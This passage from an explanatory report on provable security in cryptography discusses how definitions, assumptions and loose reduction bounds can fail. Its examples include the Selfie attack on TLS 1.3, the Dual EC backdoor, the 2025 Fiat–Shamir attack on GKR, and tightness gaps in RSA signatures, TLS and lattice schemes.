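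In 2015 a draft of the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses to issue certificates, which browsers rely on to identify websites, was vulnerable to the same technique. Under the draft, a site's owner could prove control of its domain name by signing a challenge from Let's Encrypt and publishing the signature in the domain's public records. An attacker could request a certificate for the same domain, receive a different challenge, and construct a key under which the owner's published signature was valid for the new challenge. The calculation is the same as Bob's, with the hash of the new challenge in place of h. According to Koblitz and Menezes, an attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website this way and intercepted its traffic. The designers fixed the protocol before it went into use.

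A more recent case concerns cryptographic certificates for machine-learning models. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that its model is, say, accurate on a set of test data, while revealing nothing else about the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues point out in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that most definitions cover only the model's behavior on the test data. A company that sees those data in advance can construct its training data so that the model does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model certified as more than 99% accurate on the test data was less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source.

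Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, three of them only if the auditor uses public data. The zero-knowledge proofs themselves were sound. The repaired definition requires that a model pass only if it has the certified property on the whole population of data, up to a small error. To meet this definition, the auditor must use test data that are independent of the model and its training data.

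### A key that works in both directions

A definition can also leave out a way of using the protocol. In TLS 1.3, two parties can skip certificates and authenticate each other with a secret key that they agreed on beforehand, called a pre-shared key. The reasoning is that if only Alice and Bob hold the key, and Alice knows that she is not the one answering, then Bob must be. Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, showed in 2019 how this fails when Alice acts both as a client and as a server with the same key:

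1. Alice opens a connection to Bob, using the key they share.
2. The attacker intercepts her messages and sends them back to her own server.
3. Alice's server holds the same key, so it accepts the connection and replies. The attacker passes the replies to Alice's client.
4. Both ends derive the same session key and complete the handshake. Alice's client believes that it has reached Bob, who may be offline.

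The attacker never learns a key or reads a message, but the mistake can still do harm. For example, if two servers use such a connection to back up each other's files, one could receive confirmation of a backup it had sent to itself.

Cryptographers wrote several proofs and formal analyses of TLS 1.3 during its development. *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* (2021) reports that Drucker and Gueron found the attack by identifying a gap in the proofs. Kobeissi (2019), in *selfie attack*, considers it unsurprising that formal verification missed the attack, because the researchers were looking for other, much more damaging kinds. That is a reasonable defense of their priorities, but it gives no assurance to a company whose machines use one key in both directions. The company can avoid the attack by using each key in only one direction, or by having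 both sides check each other's identities during the handshake.

### Extending the definition or adding a margin

Nobody has a general way of showing that a definition covers every attack. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), Lipton says that proving a list of attacks complete is an open problem. He also describes a 1976 talk by a researcher who was trying to prove an operating system secure. The researcher had written a formula meant to express that the system leaked no information. Lipton showed on the spot that the formula was true of every function, so proving it would have established nothing about the system. A simple precaution is to check that a system known to be insecure fails the definition.

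Extending definitions helps because a good extension separates broken designs from repaired ones. In 2009 researchers found that an attacker could insert their own data before a victim's when a TLS connection renegotiated its keys. Stebila describes a definition written in response, which TLS meets only once repaired. Extensions can also reveal new attacks. Schwenk and colleagues found their attack on CBC with encrypt-and-MAC while working out which attackers the mode could withstand. But definitions become longer and harder to check as they become more realistic.

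Koblitz and Menezes doubt that this process can ever catch up with side channels, meaning clues such as timing, power use and error messages. Formal models of such leaks usually assume a limit, for example that at most half the bits of a private key escape. They ask how anyone could ensure that real attacks stay within the limit, since leakage depends on the hardware and on how close the attacker can get. As a safety margin, they recommend extra checks that no proof requires but that might stop an unforeseen attack. Requiring signers to include their public key in the message, and recipients to check it, would have stopped the standard duplicate-signature attacks. Trustworthy timestamps on signatures and certificates would have worked too, although not every device has a reliable clock.

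Safety margins can create new problems. Programmers sometimes add dummy steps to a calculation so that its timing does not reveal the key. An attacker who can cause faults in the device may then recover key bits by seeing which faults leave the result unchanged.

The history of TLS supports using both approaches. In 2015 Cédric Fournet, who was working on a formally verified version of TLS, warned that a draft of TLS 1.3 might let an attacker delete packets from the start of a connection. The attack was only theoretical, because the deletion would probably have made the handshake fail, but the designers went back to resetting the sequence numbers whenever new keys came into use. SSH had no such reset, and in 2023 Bäumer and colleagues deleted packets from real SSH connections.

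## Weighing the hardness assumptions and idealised components

A theorem about the right protocol and the right attacker still gives no assurance if one of its assumptions is false. Since nobody can prove the assumptions, an assessor has to judge how hard people have tried to refute them.

The best evidence of hardness exists for problems that many researchers have attacked for decades for their own sake. Two examples are factoring large numbers and the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, which is to find s from the points P and sP. Many proofs make the slightly stronger assumption that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, meaning that an attacker who sees P, sP and tP cannot tell stP from a random point. Long study makes a surprise less likely but does not rule it out, as the weaknesses that AI systems found in 2026 show.

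Designers sometimes invent a new problem because they need it to complete a proof. Interactive problems, in which the attacker can query an oracle, are especially hard to judge. In the one-more discrete logarithm problem, for example, an oracle solves ℓ instances for the attacker, who must solve ℓ + 1. Koblitz and Menezes compared this problem with a similar one based on Diffie–Hellman and found that their relative difficulty depends on the group.

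An assumption deserves suspicion if it appears only in the proof of one scheme, if it comes close to restating that the scheme is secure, or if nobody has tried to attack it at the proposed parameters. Koblitz and Menezes explain that such attempts are rare because solving an obscure problem may invalidate the proof without breaking the scheme, and the designers can quickly publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem.

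When people do look, they sometimes solve the problem quickly. One encryption scheme relied on a new variant of the approximate common divisor problem, with parameters meant to force an attacker to do about 2^128 operations, but an attack recovered keys in a few seconds. Another scheme relied on quadratic equations with coefficients from an unusual distribution, and attackers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one proposed parameter set and 30 minutes for another. A problem behind a well-known blind signature scheme lasted longer, from 2001 to 2021. Some recent proof systems rely on conjectures about error-correcting codes, and Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, report that one family of these systems is less sound than the conjectures imply.

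### Dual EC

Dual EC is a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking bits. The US standards agency NIST standardized it in June 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, and its internal state is a secret number s. On the 256-bit curve, each step does two things:

- It outputs the x-coordinate of sQ without the first 16 bits.
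- It replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

The Dual EC generator was thousands of times slower than its competitors. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) recount in *Dual EC* that a speaker at a 2004 NIST workshop justified the slowness by saying that the generator offered "increased assurance" because it was based on a hard mathematical problem.

A proof followed in 2007. Brown and Gjøsteen, in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator*, showed that nobody can tell the output from random bits if three problems are hard. One is the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. The other two were new:

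- The x-logarithm problem is to tell dP, for a random number d, from xP, where x is the x-coordinate of a random point.
- The truncated point problem is to tell the shortened x-coordinate of a random point from random bits.

The x-logarithm and truncated point assumptions both come close to restating that the Dual EC generator works. Brown and Gjøsteen themselves remark that distinguishing the generator's second point from a random one, before truncation, is essentially the x-logarithm problem. The truncated point assumption amounts to the claim that the generator's final step, truncation, is sound.

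That second assumption is false at the output length in the standard. About half of all 256-bit strings are x-coordinates of points on the curve. Each 240-bit output has 2^16 = 65,536 possible completions, so on average 32,768 of them are valid. The number typically varies by about 128, and Dual EC produces outputs with more valid completions more often. An attacker can count the valid completions and guess "Dual EC" whenever more than half are valid. Brown and Gjøsteen put the advantage at about 1/641 for a single output, and an attacker can combine the evidence from many outputs. They considered this harmless if the outputs serve as keys, but not if they serve as pads for encryption. Gjøsteen had sent NIST a paper about the bias three months before the standard appeared, but NIST kept the output length.

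Brown and Gjøsteen's proof requires Q to be random, a condition that turned out to matter much more. They explain what happens if Q is not random, including the case where an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ.

1. The attacker sees one output and tries all 2^16 values of the missing bits. One of them gives the x-coordinate of the point R = sQ, and the curve equation then gives R itself, up to a sign that makes no difference.
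2. The attacker computes dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state.
3. From that state the attacker can compute every later output, including any that become secret keys.

Finding d for two random points means solving a discrete logarithm problem. Whoever generates the points can avoid this by choosing d first and calculating one point from the other.

The points in the standard came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which told the standards committee that it had generated them "in a secure, classified way". The committee could have derived Q from public data by a fixed procedure, which would have made it very hard for anyone to know d. According to a 2004 email, the NSA had blocked this idea. The final standard explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and products that used other points could not get US government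 certification. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew d, and kept the algorithm.

In 2013, leaked NSA documents led newspapers to report that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the preferred or default generator in its software library, BSAFE. Nobody outside the agency has found d for the standard's points, so Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven other researchers tested the attack by putting their own points into several libraries. TLS sends some random numbers unencrypted and derives keys from others. With the C version of BSAFE, the researchers recovered the generator's state from one connection in under three seconds on 16 processors. The Java version took up to 64 minutes.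 NIST has since retracted Dual EC (Woodage and Shumow, *An Analysis of NIST SP 800-90A*).

Addressing the broken assumption would also have helped against the back door. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the obvious fix for the bias, dropping far more bits from each output, would have left the attacker with too many missing bits to guess. An assessor who finds "let Q be a random point" in a theorem should ask who chose Q and how an outsider could check.

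### The random oracle model

Many proofs treat a hash function as a random oracle, which returns a random value for each new message and the same value whenever that message is repeated. Bellare and Rogaway introduced the model to prove practical schemes secure, including a version of RSA signatures called Full Domain Hash.

In that scheme, the hash is a number between 0 and N − 1, and the validity check is the one from the earlier RSA example. The proof assumes that, for a random number y, nobody can feasibly find an s for which s^e leaves the remainder y when divided by N. The reduction has to solve this problem with the help of a forger, and it has no private key with which to answer the forger's requests for signatures. Control of the oracle makes up for that:

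1. When the forger asks for the hash of a new message, the reduction picks a random s, computes the remainder of s^e and returns it as the hash. In the earlier toy example with N = 55 and e = 3, it would pick 7 and then declare the hash to be 13.
2. If the forger later wants a signature on that message, the reduction already has one, namely s.
3. For one hash request, chosen at random, the reduction returns y.
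4. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the forgery solves the problem for y.

The reduction receives every message the forger hashes and chooses the answers, which cryptographers call programming the oracle. With SHA-256 it could do neither, because the forger can compute the function itself. Koblitz and Menezes report Daniel Bernstein's suggestion to read such a theorem as a statement about attacks that do not exploit any feature of the hash function. If the scheme is meant to resist quantum computers, the proof must also allow for an attacker who can query the oracle on many inputs in superposition. Papers handle this differently. *Lattice-based extended withdrawability* (2026), for example, states most results for ordinary queries and extends them to quantum queries in a remark.

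Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that a signature scheme can be proved secure in the random oracle model yet be insecure with every real hash function. They take a secure scheme and add a contrived rule. Before signing, the signer runs the message as a program, with the message as its input, and publishes the private key if the output equals the message's hash. A program cannot predict a random oracle's output, so with a 256-bit hash each attempt has about one chance in 2^256 of succeeding. With a real hash function, the attacker can request a signature on the function's source code, which computes the right hash when run, so the signer publishes the key. Replacing the hash function doesn't help, since the attacker can submit the code of the new one.

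Koblitz and Menezes have argued since *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that such examples have little bearing on practice. In their view, every known failure involved a contrived protocol that broke obvious rules of cryptographic design. A textbook passage quoted in *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (2025) likewise says that nobody had mounted a real-world attack on a "natural" scheme that had a random-oracle proof.

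They add that avoiding random oracles can make a scheme worse. Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin designed an RSA-type signature that doesn't need them. The public key consists of N and a random number t, and a signature s is valid if s^h leaves the remainder t when divided by N. The duplicate-signature attack is trivial against this scheme. To claim someone else's signature, an attacker picks any other modulus, computes the remainder of s^h for that modulus, and publishes it as the new t.

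### Generic groups and ideal ciphers

Some proofs that avoid random oracles depend on a different ideal component. In the generic group model, the attacker sees only a random label for each group element and must ask an oracle to combine elements. Shoup proved that finding a discrete logarithm in a group of prime order q then takes on the order of √q steps. But real groups have structure that the labels hide, such as the coordinates that made the attack on Bluetooth pairing possible. Koblitz and Menezes consider this model further from reality than a random oracle, because a good hash function has no visible structure to exploit. They criticize a short signature scheme by Boneh and Boyen whose main attraction was a proof without random oracles. The proof assumes that an unusual variant of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, and the evidence offered for this assumption comes from the generic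 group model.

The ideal cipher model treats a block cipher as a separate random permutation for each key, and lets everyone query these permutations in both directions. This demands more than the pseudorandomness of AES in the opening example, which concerns only a random key that the attacker doesn't know. An ideal cipher must also behave randomly under keys the attacker knows or chooses. In theory the model is no stronger than the random oracle model, because cryptographers can build an ideal cipher from a random oracle and vice versa. However, the known construction of a cipher from a random oracle has a very weak security bound.

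A label such as "standard model" is therefore little help in deciding how much to trust a proof. A random-oracle proof based on factoring can deserve more trust than a proof that uses no idealised components but relies on a problem nobody has studied.

### The Fiat–Shamir transform and the 2025 attack

A signer has no good reason to run a program that a stranger sends as a message, but some proof systems are designed to handle other people's programs. In these systems, a prover runs a program and convinces a verifier that the output is correct, and the verifier does far less work than it would by rerunning the program. Several blockchain networks rely on such systems.

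In an interactive proof, the verifier sends random challenges that the prover cannot predict. The Fiat–Shamir transform, published in 1986, replaces each challenge with a hash of everything sent so far. The prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it by recomputing the hashes. Many digital signature schemes use the same method.

If the hash input omits part of the statement, a cheating prover can choose that part after seeing the challenge. To prevent this, *VRMaaS* (2026), a prototype for proving that a machine-learning service computed its scores correctly, hashes the complete statement and all earlier messages. Under its security argument, which treats the hash function as a random oracle, a prover who makes Q queries gains at most Q/2^κ from the transform, where κ is the hash length in bits.

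Pointcheval and Stern proved in 1996 that Fiat–Shamir signatures are secure in the random oracle model. Goldwasser and Kalai showed in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* that the transform turns some secure identification schemes, designed to make it fail, into signatures that are insecure with any hash function. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a widely used style of proof system, based on a protocol called GKR, that was not designed to fail.

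In a simplified version of the attack, the prover claims that a program outputs two zeros. Let a and b be the actual outputs. The verifier takes a challenge r from a huge range of numbers and checks the single equation (1 − r)a + rb = 0 instead of checking a and b separately. The GKR protocol then traces this equation back through the computation to the program's inputs. If a and b are not both zero, at most one value of r satisfies the equation, so a cheating prover has almost no chance of passing if r is random.

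1. The cheating prover writes a program that contains the Fiat–Shamir hash function. While running, the program calculates the challenge r that the verifier will derive for this very proof.
2. The program outputs a = r and b = r − 1. These cannot both be zero, so the claim is false.
3. The verifier's check succeeds anyway, because (1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0. If r is 5, the outputs are 5 and 4, and the check gives −20 + 20.
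4. The prover completes the remaining steps honestly, since the equation really does hold for the program's outputs.

In the interactive protocol, the prover has to commit to the program and its inputs before the verifier picks r. In the random oracle model, the program cannot contain the hash function, because a random oracle has no code. The attack works only after a real hash function replaces the oracle, and it works for every choice of function. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any program so that a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false output. The rewritten program still computes the same thing, so testing its behavior would not reveal the change.

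Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting as theory but the situation still highly contrived, and he expects no practical break from it. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call it particularly alarming because it threatens deployed systems. The protocol in the attack is a natural one, so it is an exception to Koblitz and Menezes's claim about contrived protocols. Only the program is contrived, and a cheating prover has good reason to write such a program. The danger therefore depends on who writes the program. A service that accepts programs from strangers is much more exposed than one that proves a single program its users have reviewed line by line. The attack does not apply to ordinary signatures, because the signer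 proves knowledge of a private key rather than the result of an arbitrary computation.

One defense is to accept only programs too simple to compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, since hash functions are designed to be simple and fast, while proof systems must handle large programs. They propose adding a puzzle, which the prover gets by hashing the messages so far. The prover solves it, then hashes the messages together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the program is allowed, so the program cannot compute its own challenge. The verifier can still check a solution quickly. The prover can't give the program the solution as an input, because the puzzle depends on the inputs. Arnon and Yogev prove this secure for three-message protocols, in a model where the program may query the random oracle. They leave protocols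 with more rounds to future work and do not rule out attacks that exploit the code of a real hash function in some other way.

The problem extends beyond GKR. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, attacks systems that convert a program into a set of equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. Variants of the Spartan and Aurora systems are vulnerable if they derive the first challenge from the program. Fenzi proves that deriving it from the finished equations instead makes the system as secure as it would be for equations that no program generated.

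Proofs for practical systems still use the random oracle model. In *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments*, Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2025) used it to close a gap in the theory and obtain a security proof for Plonk, a popular proof system. More cautiously, *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves only the interactive protocol. It cites the 2025 attack as the reason for caution and makes no claim about the non-interactive version that runs in practice.

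## Working out what the bound guarantees in numbers

A reduction can be correct and rest on a credible assumption but still guarantee very little. It turns an attack on the scheme into a way to solve the hard problem, but that method may take much longer than the attack or succeed much less often. Breaking the scheme could then be far easier than solving the problem, and the theorem would still hold.

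Koblitz and Menezes measure this loss with a ratio. Suppose an attacker breaks the scheme in time T with probability ε, and the reduction uses that attacker to solve the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is

T′ε / (Tε′).

Time divided by success probability is roughly the work needed for one success. An attack that takes 2^60 steps and works once in 2^20 attempts needs about 2^80 steps per success. If solving the hard problem takes at least 2^128 steps by this measure, breaking the scheme takes at least 2^128 divided by the gap. With a gap of 2^40, a 128-bit problem gives a guarantee of 128 − 40 = 88 bits. This is a lower limit, and the best real attack may take many more steps.

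An asymptotic security theorem may guarantee nothing at a specific parameter size. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large composite n and outputting a few bits after each squaring. An asymptotic theorem allows on the order of log log n bits per squaring, which some authors take to mean 9 bits for a 768-bit modulus. Koblitz and Menezes put those values into the best concrete theorems available. One theorem guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number, and the other only against attackers who ran for a tiny fraction of a step.

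### One signature scheme, several guarantees

Full Domain Hash, the RSA signature scheme from the discussion of random oracles, shows how much the guarantee depends on the proof. Assume that inverting RSA takes 2^128 steps, which requires a modulus of about 3,000 bits. Assume also that the forger computes 2^60 hashes and sees 2^30 signatures, the example values in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996).

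The reduction described earlier succeeds only if the forger picks the one message whose hash is the RSA challenge y, which happens about once in 2^60 times. Ignoring the RSA computation for each hash request, the reduction takes about as long to run as the forger. The gap is therefore about 2^60, so the theorem guarantees only 2^68 steps of work.

Coron, in *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash*, reduced the loss in 2000 by placing y in many answers instead of one:

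1. For each hash request, the reduction picks a random r and computes the remainder of r^e modulo N. It usually returns this value, but for about one message in 2^30 it first multiplies the value by y. Both kinds of answer look uniformly random to the forger.
2. If the forger wants a signature on an ordinary message, the reduction returns r. If the message is one of those with y in the hash, the reduction has no signature to give and fails.
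3. If the final forgery is on a message with y in the hash, dividing the forged signature by r gives the solution for y.

The probability that all 2^30 signature requests fall on ordinary messages is about 37%, and the probability that the forgery falls on a useful message is about 1 in 2^30. Placing y in more answers would raise the second probability but lower the first. The guarantee rises to about 2^98, or 2^96.6 after accounting for the 37%. The number of hashes no longer affects the guarantee. This helps in practice because a signer can refuse to sign more than 2^20 or 2^30 messages, but nobody can stop a forger from computing hashes.

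Katz and Wang (2003), in *Efficiency improvements for signature schemes with tight security reductions*, changed the scheme slightly to remove nearly all of the remaining loss. The signer adds one secretly chosen bit to the message before hashing, so each message has two possible hashes. The signer always uses the same bit for the same message. The reduction prepares one hash so that it can compute the signature, and places y in the other. It can then answer every signature request, and half of all forgeries solve the problem because the forger cannot tell which bit the signer would have used.

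Bellare and Rogaway had already proposed a scheme called PSS, which adds a long random seed instead of one bit. The reduction picks the seeds for the signatures it has to produce, so it can prepare those hashes in advance and place y in all the others.

| Scheme and proof | Approximate loss | Guaranteed work |
|---|---|---|
| Full Domain Hash, Bellare and Rogaway | 2^60 | 2^68 |
| Full Domain Hash, Coron | 2^31.4 | 2^96.6 |
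| One added bit, Katz and Wang | 2 | 2^127 |
| PSS, Bellare and Rogaway | almost none | almost 2^128 |

Coron's proof raised the amount of work that a forger provably needs, but it did not make signatures harder to forge, because the first two rows describe the same scheme. Nobody has published a general attack on Full Domain Hash that takes less work than inverting RSA.

### A loss that matches an attack

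Some losses do correspond to attacks. Suppose 2^32 users, about 4.3 billion, each have a random 128-bit key for a message authentication code, and an attacker wants to forge a message from any one of them. A simple reduction guesses which user the attacker will succeed against, so it loses a factor of 2^32. Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011), in *Another Look at Tightness*, showed that attackers can exploit this factor:

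1. The attacker obtains every user's tag on the same message and stores the tags in a table.
2. The attacker tries one key after another, computes the tag on that message and looks it up in the table.
3. If the tag is there, the attacker tests the key on a second message from the same user, to rule out a coincidence.

Each trial key belongs to one of the users with probability 2^32/2^128, so the attacker needs about 2^96 trials instead of 2^128. The attacker cannot choose whose key they find, but any user's key may be enough. With 80-bit keys, the same attack would take only 2^48 trials.

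Koblitz and Menezes report attacks with the same speed-up on several encryption schemes that have security proofs for a single user. In *Another look at HMAC* (2013), they describe a practical attack of this kind on a standardized version of the authentication code HMAC. Longer keys make such attacks harder, as does anything that makes the users' computations differ. For example, TLS 1.3 mixes a secret value specific to each connection into its encryption nonces, so an attacker cannot simply build one table for all connections.

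### How much data one TLS key can protect

The encryption scheme at the start of the report had a bound with an added term, which grew with the square of the number of messages. Such terms limit how much data one key should protect. AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption in TLS, has a similar term. Günther (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a draft from a research group that advises on internet standards, gives the attacker's advantage against confidentiality as at most

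(s + q + 1)² / 2^129,

where q is the number of messages and s is their total length in 128-bit blocks. The formula treats AES as a random permutation and requires that nonces never repeat.

A TLS record holds at most 2^14 bytes, or 1,024 blocks. The designers of TLS wanted this advantage to stay below 2^-60, so s + q must stay below about 2^34.5. That allows about 2^24.5 (roughly 24 million) full-sized records, or about 390 gigabytes, before the two sides have to switch to a new key.

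The term comes from the difference between AES and a random function. An attacker who sees enough blocks can notice this difference from the lack of repeats. The advantage the theorem permits quadruples each time the amount of data doubles, but messages do not suddenly become readable at 390 gigabytes.

The probability of forgery has a separate bound, 2v(L + 1)/2^128, where v is the number of attempts and L is the maximum message length in blocks. TLS over TCP closes the connection after one failed attempt, so v is 1 and the bound is about 2^-117. Shorter tags allow far fewer attempts. For an AES mode with 64-bit tags and messages of ordinary packet size, Günther allows only 2^13 forgery attempts to keep the attacker's advantage below 2^-50.

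The single-key formulas also leave out attacks on the key itself. An attacker who can perform 2^80 AES operations finds a particular 128-bit key with probability 2^-48, far above the 2^-60 target, however little data the key has protected. Günther's draft forbids applying the single-key limits to multiple keys, including successive keys within one connection. The 390-gigabyte figure therefore applies only to one key in isolation. A service with millions of connections has to use the draft's multi-key formulas, which account for the number of keys and the attacker's computing power.

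### The TLS 1.3 handshake

Before TLS can encrypt records, the client and server need a shared key. For years, the proofs for this step gave no useful numbers because the reductions had to guess which client session and which server session the attacker would target. With S sessions there are up to S² pairs, so the bound multiplied the chance of solving a Diffie–Hellman problem by S².

With the best general methods, an attacker who takes t steps can solve the problem on a 256-bit elliptic curve with probability about t²/2^256, which is 2^-96 for 2^80 steps. A system designed for 128-bit security should limit this attacker's probability of success to 2^80/2^128, or 2^-48. With 2^35 sessions, the older bound gives 2^-26, which is above that target. With 2^55 sessions, it gives 2^14, so the theorem guarantees nothing, because every probability is at most 1.

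In 2020, Denis Diemert and Tibor Jager, and separately Hannah Davis and Felix Günther, published proofs without the quadratic loss. Their reductions avoid the guessing that caused it by placing a differently disguised copy of the Diffie–Hellman challenge in every session, much as Coron places y in many hashes, and can undo the disguise wherever the attacker succeeds. The proofs still lose a factor equal to the number of users, because the reduction for signatures has to guess whose signature the attacker will forge. With 2^30 users, the same calculation gives about 2^-66, well below the target.

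Davis and Günther's proof and Diemert and Jager's both rely on stronger assumptions to achieve this. They treat hash functions as random oracles, and they assume that the Diffie–Hellman problem stays hard even if the attacker has an oracle that checks proposed solutions. The reduction needs this oracle to detect when the attacker has hashed the correct shared secret. TLS users got a much better guarantee without any change to the protocol or its curves.

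### Lattice schemes and the hardest instances

Many schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on Learning With Errors (LWE). The attacker receives many linear equations in the same secret numbers, each with a small random error, and has to find the secret or tell the equations from random ones. Oded Regev proved that a fast algorithm for random instances of LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for every instance of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The problem is to find a set of independent lattice vectors whose longest member is within a factor γ of the shortest possible.

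Chris Peikert, a leading lattice cryptographer, has written that reductions like Regev's, from a lattice problem to LWE, give "a true lower bound on security" and prevent the unexpected weaknesses found in other schemes. *Another Look at Tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2016) put concrete parameters into Regev's theorem and found a tightness gap of 2^504, which means that an algorithm solving LWE in time T would yield a lattice algorithm that takes time 2^504 · T. Nobody could run that lattice algorithm, so even an instant LWE solver would not contradict the belief that the lattice problem is infeasible in practice.

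The reduction loses so much because it calls the LWE solver repeatedly, first to amplify a small advantage and then to obtain shorter and shorter lattice vectors. An asymptotic theorem allows any polynomial loss, but in dimension 1,024 a factor of n^50 is 2^500. Koblitz and Menezes add that researchers have hardly studied the lattice problem for the relevant values of γ and know only that it is hard for much smaller γ and easy for much larger γ. The step from LWE to the complete encryption scheme can lose more.

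Designers therefore choose parameters based on how much computation the best known attacks need. The usual attack repeatedly searches for short vectors in smaller blocks of the lattice. Larger blocks yield shorter vectors, but by a common estimate, one search in a block of dimension β takes 2^(0.292β) steps. Designers calculate how large β must be to recover the secret, then adjust the scheme's dimension, modulus and error size until the attack takes more steps than their target. Regev's theorem would not apply directly to the US encryption standard ML-KEM even without the gap, because ML-KEM uses smaller errors than the theorem requires and equations with extra algebraic structure.

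Peikert's argument is still somewhat useful as design advice. A reduction from the hardest instances suggests that random LWE instances have no general structural weakness, which is a reason to choose LWE over a newly invented problem. But an assessor who wants to know whether a particular key size gives 128 bits of security has to look at the known attacks.

### The NMAC and HMAC dispute

The same theorem can give different numbers depending on which attacks on the underlying tool the assessor considers. HMAC, which TLS and SSH use, builds a message authentication code from a hash function. Most proofs about HMAC start with a close relative, NMAC. Hash functions such as MD5 process a message block by block with a compression function f, which combines the current c-bit state with the next block. NMAC hashes the message from a secret starting state, then applies f to the result with a second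 secret key.

In *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (2006), Bellare proved that NMAC is a pseudorandom function if f is. For an attacker who makes q queries of at most m blocks each,

Adv_nmac ≤ Adv_f(A1) + (q(q−1)/2) · (2m · Adv_f(A2) + 2^-c).

A1 and A2 are the attackers on f that the reduction produces, and A2 makes only two queries. The theorem has two versions. In one, the reduction explicitly constructs A2, which runs for as long as the attacker on NMAC. In the other, A2 runs only for the time of about m computations of f, but it has a pair of messages especially likely to collide built into it. Such a pair exists, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it.

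Bellare originally used the faster A2 and assumed that no attack on f works better than trying keys. An attacker with time for m trials then has an advantage of about m/2^c, and the bound reaches 1 at q = 2^(c/2)/m queries. For MD5, with c = 128 and messages of up to m = 2^20 blocks, NMAC therefore seemed secure for 2^44 queries.

Koblitz and Menezes objected in 2012 that if A2 may contain information that nobody can find, the assumption about f must also cover other attackers that contain such information, and some of them do much better than trying keys. One such attacker contains the message block for which the fifth output bit of f is 1 for the most keys. Even if the bits were fair coin tosses, the numbers of ones and zeros across 2^128 keys would typically differ by about 2^64. By requesting the output on that block and checking the bit, the attacker gains an advantage of about 2^-64,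 compared with 2^-108 from trying 2^20 keys. With this larger advantage, the bound reaches 1 at 2^(c/4)/√m queries, which is 2^22 for MD5. Koblitz and Menezes call even that optimistic, since a particular compression function may have worse weaknesses of this kind.

Koblitz and Menezes called the problem a fundamental flaw in the proof. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) quotes their later note that Bellare strongly objected to the word "flaw". Bellare told Koblitz by email that a concrete treatment of security is "inherently non-uniform", meaning that it always includes attackers with unfindable advice, and that he had expected readers to know this. Many theorists share his preference and say that proofs against such attackers are stronger. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the assumption becomes stronger too, and that years of failed attacks by real algorithms are no evidence for this stronger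 assumption.

In a 2014 revision, Bellare conceded that the earlier estimates had been too optimistic and recalculated them with the version of A2 that the reduction can construct. The result is 2^(c/3)/m^(1/3) queries, or 2^36 for MD5. The revision also mentions that Pietrzak (2013), in *A Closer Look at HMAC*, had found an attack that contradicts a better bound claimed by Koblitz and Menezes.

| Basis of the estimate for MD5, with messages of up to 2^20 blocks | Queries |
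|---|---|
| Bellare's original estimate | 2^44 |
| Same theorem with non-constructible attacks on f | at most 2^22 |
| Bellare's revised estimate with a constructible reduction | 2^36 |
| Best known general attack on NMAC | 2^54 |

According to Bellare, a new proof by Pietrzak closes the gap between the revised estimate and the best attack. The 2006 theorem was correct, but Bellare made a mistake when he derived a number from it. He applied an assumption based on practical attacks to an attacker that nobody can construct. The dispute is less pressing for a larger hash function. For SHA-256, where c = 256, the same pessimistic and revised formulas give about 2^54 and 2^79 queries.

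### Responding to a loose bound

Bellare and Rogaway consider a loose proof better than none, and they recommended Full Domain Hash over the RSA standards of the time, which had no comparable proof. Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar doubt that loose proofs have much practical value. Koblitz and Menezes add that nobody should dismiss a large gap until someone has ruled out a matching attack, for example with a tight proof. A reader can find the step in the proof that causes each loss and ask whether an attacker could benefit from it. When the proof has to guess a user, the loss corresponds to an attack on many users at once, but no known attack matches the loss from guessing a hash request.

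A designer who wants the theorem to cover the real system can choose larger parameters. The original proof for Full Domain Hash guarantees that forging a signature takes 2^128 steps only if inverting RSA takes 2^188. That requires a modulus of more than 7,000 bits, which makes signing roughly ten times slower. Bellare and Rogaway calculated in 1996 that Full Domain Hash needed a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee of PSS with a 1,024-bit modulus.

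Changing the scheme, as in PSS, is usually more efficient, but tightness can be a poor guide to which design is safer. Koblitz and Menezes compare elliptic-curve encryption in which all users share one curve with a version in which each user chooses their own. Only the shared-curve version has a known tight reduction from attacking a given user to attacking any user, yet it would be odd to conclude that sharing a curve makes keys safer.

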